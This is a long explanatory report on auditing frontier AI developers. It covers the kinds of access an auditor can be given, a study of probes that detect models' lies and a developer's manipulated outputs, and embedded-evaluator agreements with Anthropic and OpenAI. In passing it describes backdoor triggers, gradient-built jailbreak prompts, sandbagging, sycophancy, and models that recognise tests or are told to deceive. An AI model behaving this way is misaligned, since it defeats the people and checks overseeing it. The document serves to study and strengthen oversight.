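Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. If he wins, someone with access to the company's internal systems will have to check that it has done so.

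## How much access an auditor needs

An auditor can only assess what the developer lets her see and do. With an ordinary ChatGPT account, she could test whether ChatGPT answers dangerous questions, but not whether OpenAI had isolated its test environments, as it promised to do after the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers usually sort access into four kinds, as defined in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024).

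### Black, grey, white and outside the box

With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and studies the system's outputs. She could reword the 300 questions about pathogens and discover that the model answers them when they appear in a scene from a novel. But she would probably miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. If the trigger were a random string of eight lower-case letters, she would have about 209 billion strings to try.

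Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, often its log-probabilities. Before a model writes each word, it gives every possible next word a probability, and log-probabilities are the logarithms of these numbers. Suppose a model starts its reply to a dangerous question with "Certainly" 0.1 per cent of the time and otherwise refuses. An auditor who saw only the replies would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing "Certainly" at least once. With log-probabilities, she could read its probability after asking once. However, she could not learn from these numbers whether the model usually refused because it had recognised a test.

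With white-box access, the auditor can use all the weights and activations and can fine-tune the model (train it further). She can also compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output. To attack the safeguards, she can use gradients to estimate which replacement for each word in a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, make the best replacement, and repeat. The resulting prompt often looks like gibberish that no human tester would think of. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, using open models. But examining the released model's weights would not show the auditor whether the company's own staff use another version with no filter.

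Outside-the-box access covers materials other than the model itself, such as source code, training data, documents and internal test results. An auditor who could search the training data might find that the developer had trained the model on the 300 test questions. But she could not tell from documents alone how the model would respond to a question that nobody at the company had asked it. She can combine this access with any other kind.

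The boundary between grey-box and white-box access is not settled. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, allow fine-tuning on the auditor's own data under grey-box access, but require white-box access to change the training objective. If a statute promised auditors "grey-box access", a developer could therefore dispute whether it had to let them fine-tune the model.

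### Why outputs may not be enough

As far as the public knew at the start of 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had mostly worked with black-box access and brief documents such as model cards. Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked for the auditor Apollo Research, argue that rigorous audits need more than this.

An auditor who can only query a system cannot test every possible input, because there are far too many. She has to guess which ones matter, and her results depend on her guesses. A developer that knows her questions can train the model to handle them well and leave the underlying fault in place. She also cannot study the parts of the system separately, so she may be unable to tell whether the filter or the model refused a request. If she finds a failure, she learns little about its cause. The developer can train the model on that example, but this may not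 remove the fault.

Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might want to know whether a model changes its answers to suit conservative or liberal users. By comparing answers, she can find cases where it does, but she cannot prove that there are no others. With white-box access, she could train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier failed, she would have stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to users' politics.

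This test can reassure an auditor only if the classifier fails, and it might fail simply because the auditor used a poor one. A successful classifier would show that the model represents the user's politics, but not that it panders to her.

The evidence on attacks is mixed too. Gradients work especially well for attacking image models, because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can't do the same to a word. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, but they still want auditors to use both because the two methods find different failures. In the more recent AuditBench experiments, an AI investigator found the most hidden behaviours with tools that used only the models' outputs. Casper and colleagues therefore make a strong case for white-box access when auditors are looking for faults that seldom appear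 in outputs, such as backdoors, but they do not show that every audit needs it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. Outputs are concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, and an auditor can collect them however the system works inside. This position is compatible with the argument that black-box access is insufficient, since something can be necessary without being sufficient. But the paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is too strong for models that can recognise a test, because they may behave differently during one.

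### What the labels leave out

Two auditors with black-box access may learn very different things. One may have the released product and a commercial account that limits how many questions she can send. The other may have a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and permission to switch off the filters. If the helpful-only version cannot answer questions about pathogens, the model may well lack the knowledge. If it can, the product's safety depends on its refusal training and filters.

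Auditors can use earlier checkpoints to see how a behaviour developed. As Claude Sonnet 4.5's training went on, its outputs mentioned much more often that it might be in a test, and an outsider could have measured that change only by testing several checkpoints. Auditors also need computing power to fine-tune a large model or run long tasks.

Auditors are often short of time. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. A longer audit can delay the release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, leaving the auditor with findings that no longer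 apply to the released version.

Auditors can also lack information. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model in 2025, OpenAI attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. An auditor with the full internal reports could have checked this.

The Code requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (ALs) to make the term more concrete:

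| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries before release, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought, and filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data, control over how the model selects words, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, and direct access to the filters |
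| Information | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions and tools, assertions about internal tests, and how the filters work and perform | Settings for running the model and its tools, and a detailed account of how the developer tested it | A breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds and rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
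| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with significantly greater abilities | Models with a step change in abilities, when release depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 matches what the Code calls "best practice", AL2 "the state of the art" and AL3 "more innovative" methods, though they acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways. In January 2026 they considered AL2 clearly feasible for developers, but knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. OpenAI's November agreements, which can include access to source code and training data, go beyond AL2 in some respects.

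None of the three levels includes a right to interview staff, although Brundage and colleagues expect interviews from their second level of assurance up. Staff could tell an auditor why the company abandoned a test, or tell her about records she might not otherwise know to ask for.

An auditor's access can be generous in one respect and poor in another. After the attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

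Charnock and colleagues conclude that the different aspects of an auditor's access do not appear to be substitutes for one another. A backdoor, for example, would be very hard to detect with black-box access even if the auditor had the whole training set. But they suggest that log-probabilities can partly compensate for a short deadline by giving the auditor more precise results from fewer queries.

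### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured some of these trade-offs. In their experiments, a small neural network, which they call a probe, stands in for the auditor. The probe receives the information an auditor would have, S, and learns from labelled examples to estimate the right answer, ψ. If the task is to detect lies, S might be a question and the model's reply, and ψ whether the reply is a lie. The probe does not need the model's activations as input, unlike the linear probes that interpretability researchers use.

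The researchers varied three resources:

- **Access (ℓ)** starts with the model's output and then adds the scores or probabilities behind it. After that it adds the activations of the model's hidden layers, the successive stages of its computation, working backwards from the output.
- **Data (n)** is the number of queries or transcripts the probe can use.
- **Compute (p)** is the number of adjustable values in the probe, which stands for the auditor's computing power.

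The researchers trained probes for each combination of ℓ, n and p, with 64 runs per combination, and tested them on new cases. P(ℓ, n, p) is the best performance they found with those resources. A level curve connects combinations with the same P, as a contour line connects places of the same height. If a probe with little access and much data lies on the same curve as one with more access and less data, the auditor can trade one resource for the other. If adding layers never changes P, further access has no value for that task.

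#### Estimating a fairness gap

For the first task, the probe had to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups. If a classifier approves 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, its fairness gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding some for a large gap and penalising others for one. They trained the probes on 1,155 of these classifiers and tested the probes on 253 others. Each estimate used 4 to 100 queries.

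Data and compute mattered more than access to the classifier. Going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller probes. Using a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while access to more of the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, an auditor could make quite accurate estimates from the classifier's yes-or-no answers alone.

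The gap is the difference between two average outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can estimate it without access to the model's activations. Suppose that a classifier approves about half of each group. With two people from each group, her estimate would have a standard error of 0.5, far larger than a gap of 0.15. With 50 from each group, the standard error would fall to 0.1, and with a few thousand queries in total, to about 0.02.

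#### Detecting manipulated answers

In the second task, the developer cheats by returning the classifier's response to a different applicant from the one the auditor asked about. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task. For each query, they chose a substitute applicant who resembled the original but received the opposite decision with similar confidence. The probe had to distinguish the false responses from the genuine ones.

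The probe's score is on the same scale as EvalDetectBench, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. When the probe saw only the yes-or-no decisions, it scored about 0.50 however much data or compute it had. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, seeing the raw score behind the decision added 0.08, and seeing the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, closest to the input, added 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per classifier made little difference, and a larger probe seldom helped.

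An auditor cannot tell from a plausible decision alone which applicant it belongs to, whereas the model's early layers still carry traces of the applicant's details. But the result depends on how well the developer cheats. When the researchers chose substitutes without matching the classifier's confidence, the raw score was enough for nearly perfect detection. A more skilful developer might also fabricate activations, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder. An auditor who could run a copy of the model she had verified would not have to rely on the developer's report of its answers.

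#### Detecting lies

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Their transcripts came from Liars' Bench, the collection of lies and honest answers. In the training examples, a user asked whether a simple statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. When told to lie about whether Bishkek is a city, Llama replied that it was a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

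The table gives average scores for the largest probes, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The probes without access to a hidden layer used the reply and a summary of its log-probabilities.

| Resources | Mistral 24B | Gemma 27B | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts, no hidden layer | 0.691 | 0.788 | 0.728 | 0.701 | 0.727 |
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 0.883 | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.904 |
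| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.849 | 0.930 | 0.936 | 0.983 | 0.924 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.981 |

How well extra data made up for less access varied by model. On Gemma, 3,000 transcripts without access to a hidden layer were almost exactly as useful as 100 with it. On Mistral the 3,000 transcripts were more useful, and on Qwen they were much less useful. Goyal and colleagues warn that an access rule calibrated on one model may be wrong for another.

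Access to layers beyond the first hidden layer soon added little. With 3,000 transcripts, the average was 0.981 with one layer and 0.993 with all six layers tested. Mistral gained the most from the deeper layers. With the same number of transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at any level of access.

The black-box scores understate how well a person could detect lies from the same replies, because the probe received only a compressed count of the words in them. The lies in these examples were false answers to simple factual questions, and the honest replies were correct, so a human auditor with an encyclopedia could have told nearly all of them apart without seeing the model's activations.

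#### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

An auditor is more likely to need a model's activations to detect lies that she cannot check by looking up the facts. Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on three kinds of these lies without retraining them. With the most data and full access, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

In one test, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked only whether the model knew the answer to a question about biological, chemical or cyber weapons. A reply counted as a lie if the model denied knowledge it had shown under neutral conditions. Probes that used every layer scored 0.87 on Qwen, 0.68 on Mistral and 0.56 on Llama. Some of Qwen's score probably came from the wording, since a "yes" is easy to tell from an "I don't know". Among replies that denied knowledge, the probes scored only 0.62 on Qwen, 0.69 on Mistral and 0.62 on Llama. An auditor would face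 much the same problem in judging whether a model that claimed to know nothing about pathogens was lying.

Another test asked models to choose the right answer to such a question. A model lied if its answer differed from the one it gave under neutral conditions. More access made the probes slightly worse on this test. Going from log-probabilities to every layer lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.49 on Llama and from 0.56 to 0.47 on Mistral, which is no better than guessing. Qwen's score hardly changed, going from 0.76 to 0.74.

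The probes did better when models falsely described their own character, for example by claiming to be selfish. Probes that used every layer scored 0.81 on Llama and 0.79 on Gemma, the only models with data for this test.

More training data did not solve the problem. For probes with at least one hidden layer, increasing the training set from 100 transcripts to 3,000 lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028, though it helped for some combinations of model and lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes learned details specific to lies told on instruction. Larger probes scored slightly higher, by 0.03 on average. An auditor who trained a detector on easy lies and reported it as 99 per cent reliable could therefore be badly wrong about how well it detects the lies that matter.

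### How far the results carry over

The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and three small hidden layers. The language models were much larger, but all were open and less capable than current frontier models. The researchers also tested only three audit tasks and got a different pattern for each.

The researchers could train and score their probes because they knew the right answers. An auditor of a new frontier model does not have thousands of its replies already labelled as lies or honest answers. Drawing the level curves also requires every level of access, which a developer may refuse. A researcher would then have to draw the curves on open models and assume that they apply to the closed one, although they differed even among the four models studied.

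A trained probe is also a limited stand-in for an auditor. It cannot interview an engineer or notice that a document contradicts a test result. Goyal and colleagues say that other methods might do better with the same resources, so P is only a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. Deeper layers that don't improve a probe's score may still be useful to someone with a better method.

The experiment also left out important uses of access, such as altering activations and fine-tuning the models. Its probes only read activations. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer restored the hidden abilities investigators were looking for. A developer could not fairly cite the small benefit of deeper layers as a reason to refuse fine-tuning.

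### Fixing a level or starting from the question

A legislature could give every auditor the same level of access, such as AL2. Developers would know what to prepare, and auditors would not have to negotiate for each item. But one level would suit some audits badly. If an auditor only wanted to measure a fairness gap, white-box access would expose the developer's secrets for little benefit. Black-box access would be useless for detecting the manipulated decisions in the second task.

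Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify the combination of access, data and compute that each audit objective needs. For the claim that a model will not help build a biological weapon, the requirements could differ as follows:

| Audit question | What the auditor needs | Could more queries replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the product answer ordinary dangerous requests? | The product as sold, and about 3,000 queries to support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000 | Queries are the main requirement |
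| Does the model lack the knowledge or withhold it? | A helpful-only version and the right to fine-tune it | Partly, if some wording gets past the refusal |
| Did it refuse because it recognised a test? | Its activations and permission to alter them | Partly, but it may recognise the new queries too |
| Did the developer train it on the test questions? | The training data, or a way to search it | Hardly |
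| Did the developer test the version it sells? | Both checkpoints, release records and interviews with staff | No |

If a developer refused to provide activations but offered ten times as many queries, the trade would be reasonable for the first question but poor for the third. A rule could allow such trades if the developer shows that they work for the question at hand. Evidence from another model would help, but the number of queries needed to replace activations can vary widely between models, as it did between Gemma and Qwen.

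The weakness of basing access on the audit's question is that somebody has to decide how much access the question requires. The Code's word "appropriate" lets a developer argue that a week of black-box access is enough. The legislature could reduce this problem by combining the two approaches. It could set a minimum that most safety audits need, such as the released system, a version without safeguards, the internal test results and 20 working days. The auditor could then demand deeper access by naming the question and explaining why the minimum is not enough to answer it.

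Developers would sometimes have good reason to object to a request for access, since even log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers challenge particular requests and having someone else rule on them. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used, so an auditor who lost such a dispute would have to state in her report which question she could not answer.

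## Who audits, who pays and who decides what is published

Auditors can tell readers which questions they could not answer only if they are free to publish that information. Most outside evaluators of frontier models get this freedom from an agreement with the company whose model they are testing. Their independence therefore depends on who selects them, pays them, sets the scope of their work and controls what they publish.

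Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards fail less than once in 1,000 dangerous requests, and an auditor checks the claim. If the developer chooses the auditor, it can pick someone with a reputation for leniency. If it pays her, she may hope for next year's contract. If it sets the scope of the audit, it can show her the chat product but not the unfiltered research version. If it controls publication, it can hide a finding that the safeguards fail once in 50 requests. Even an unpaid auditor chosen at random would be of little use to the public if the developer could block her report.

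### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Who selects it? | Who pays? | Who sets the scope? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The institute and the developer, unless a law lets the institute insist | Mostly the government, within its duties of confidentiality |
| Non-profit evaluator | Usually the developer, by inviting it | Mostly donors | The two sides negotiate | Anything from company approval to no company veto |
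| Commercial firm | The developer | Usually the developer | The contract | The contract |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer, which may also approve individual staff | Varies, and some take no fee | The two sides negotiate, and the developer controls the systems | Varies, but the developer can usually require redactions |

Developers cannot threaten to take their business away from a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute. But the British and American institutes have worked largely by agreement with developers, who can refuse access to unreleased models. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, officials can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. However, a government that wants its own companies to lead the industry may not welcome a damaging report.

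METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free access to their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it does not need developers' fees.

METR has also tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, so the companies had no say over any of the four matters. Evaluators can do this with any model whose weights are public, but only after its release. They learn nothing about how the company trained the model or how it uses its unreleased models.

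Commercial firms that evaluate frontier models usually depend on fees from the companies they examine. Financial auditors do too, but the law specifies which accounts they must check and requires listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion. Commercial model evaluators have no such legal backing.

An embedded evaluator works on the developer's premises and in its systems, and may come from a non-profit or a commercial firm. She can see much more than someone who tests the model from outside, but she relies on the developer for her desk, laptop and password as well as for access to the model.

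### A pilot with a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* resulted from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and shared unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its unpublished information could be made public.

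The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, and made minor edits in response to their comments. This improved on earlier arrangements, in which METR had to submit some reports for approval.

Until it approved the use of its unpublished information, a company could still leave without any announcement. Readers who see four companies in the report therefore cannot tell whether a fifth took part and left after a bad result. If the companies with the worst results tend to leave, the published findings will make the industry look safer than it is, even if every sentence in the report is true.

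The companies could also redact or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. It did not mention the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims. METR states that, apart from the cases it flagged, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

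METR is unusually frank about how depending on the companies' goodwill affected its work. It offered the silent exit partly to preserve good working relationships, and it seldom pushed back on redactions for the same reason. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. One commenter on the report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Even an evaluator that takes no money can therefore have a reason to be polite, because it wants to be invited back.

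METR saw less in its earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where unpublished evidence had influenced its conclusions. Readers could then see which conclusions they had to take on trust.

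### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also controlled the timetable of the outside inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, which two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit safety organisation carried out. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in all, so they could not have planned a six-day investigation from the start. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the researchers' own statements support the magazine's account of the inquiry's limits.

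The researchers had more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' results often missed key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. He also said the team lacked good methods for understanding what many AI agents are doing when they work together. More days on site would have helped the team read more of the material, but would not have given them those methods.

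The researchers still gave the public an account of the attack that OpenAI had not written, despite these limits and OpenAI's restrictions on their questions and on access to the main model.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The companies and the evaluators disagreed over publication for much of the autumn. In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, fearing that the findings would leak trade secrets. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, explains that the dispute was hard to settle because the same fact about a model's design can be valuable to a competitor and essential to judging the model's risks. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

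On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. The six employees have company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models.

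A model's architecture could matter to a safety assessment. For example, experts who want to keep models' reasoning readable worry about looped Transformers. An evaluator who could not see Claude's architecture would have to rely on tests or on Anthropic's word to find out whether Claude used them.

METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic having a veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed text. This gives Anthropic a reason not to cut a passage merely because it is embarrassing.

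Only METR has these terms. Anthropic describes them as the top of three tiers:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on this basis.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information. They can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
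- The top tier adds employee-like access, with similar rights to publish.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks outside evaluators of frontier models need expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Evaluators in Anthropic's own lowest tier are not free enough to meet that standard. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review. It is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

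Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for access but not for how the auditor is chosen. American bank examiners are public officials whom a bank can neither choose nor remove, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR on. METR is, however, freer to publish than bank examiners, whose findings about a bank usually stay confidential.

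Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team of six to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and he wants the team to grow as the models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as exactly the type of oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, because METR's terms make its report more believable only on the parts of the company it has time to examine.

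### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published the areas it wanted them to test and the principles it wanted them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One of the seven principles was that the company should have time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal in computer security, where publishing an unrepaired fault helps attackers, but a delay without a deadline can also postpone bad news.

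OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably between evaluators.

#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. They will study subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment or the controls on it. They will ask whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

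Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information that is intellectual property, that would create a security risk or that is technically infeasible to provide, but may not withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

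Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. According to Apollo's own summary, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish a claim made in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, to an engineer's statement that the company abandoned an important test. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

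The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, which is reasonable. But it also lets the company keep an employee's account out of the report when no document records the same fact.

#### Transluce

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms an evaluator works under. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can use a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, and read the raw chain of thought. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

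Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, a much broader category than Anthropic's list. Transluce can say if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

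Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would include an unreleased model like the one involved in the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its testers, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. Transluce describes this committee, which will receive the full findings, as an independent oversight committee. Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions to it.

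#### METR and Goodfire

OpenAI chose the training run that METR will assess first. Within that run, METR would set its own priorities, sample checkpoints, and read training and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had asked for in its October proposal. METR had said evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

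Goodfire, a commercial company, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contracting. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire may help OpenAI make safer models, but its work resembles an internal safety project more than an independent audit.

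The main terms that determine what the public will learn compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Staff and time | Excluded or withheld | What the company can cut | What the evaluator may say about limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's industry pilot | Assessment window of four weeks, covering four companies | Whatever a company chose not to provide, and companies could leave silently | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted redactions it judged highly relevant |
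| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Narrow categories defined in advance | It may say whether a redaction was justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods, and staff OpenAI has not approved | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | It may describe its conditions and how redactions affected its conclusions |
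| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with staff whom OpenAI approves | Models and tests OpenAI has not agreed to share | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | It will list refused requests and can say if restrictions affected its conclusions |

### Altman's promise

Critics compared these terms with Altman's words. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She explains in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would give an employee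 with something embarrassing to report good reason to stay silent.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's promise. He is glad that OpenAI invited credible evaluators without being forced to, but concludes that the terms do not fulfil that promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the terms unacceptable. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI could offer each evaluator different terms and keep the final say over much of what they investigate.

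OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A spokeswoman said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims. That may be true of the claims OpenAI selected, but employee-like access would also let evaluators find problems nobody had anticipated.

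The disagreement sharpened in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. OpenAI called Meinke's description a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

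El Badil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026) reports that an OpenAI technical employee known as Roon replied that the part in question was the full training run of a frontier model. Both descriptions could be accurate. A full training run contains much evidence about whether training rewards subversion, but little about what models do during internal use, which Apollo had also planned to study. These reports come from minor outlets and rest largely on social-media posts, so the details may change.

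The public learned of the dispute during the pilot, and Apollo's agreement allows it to explain its conditions and limits. In METR's industry pilot, a company that disliked the assessment could have left without an announcement. Although the right to describe limits does not increase an evaluator's access, it gives the company more reason not to refuse access.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of these arrangements has run long enough to show whether better terms make evaluators more accurate. The best experimental evidence comes from factory audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor that they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested changes to these rules in a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories.

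The researchers assigned auditors at random to about half the factories and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other teams to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the ordinary rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories they visited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

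The trial is strong evidence that what auditors report depends on who hires and pays them. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show which one mattered most. An AI regulator that copied only central payment might get a much smaller effect, particularly with evaluators such as METR that already refuse fees.

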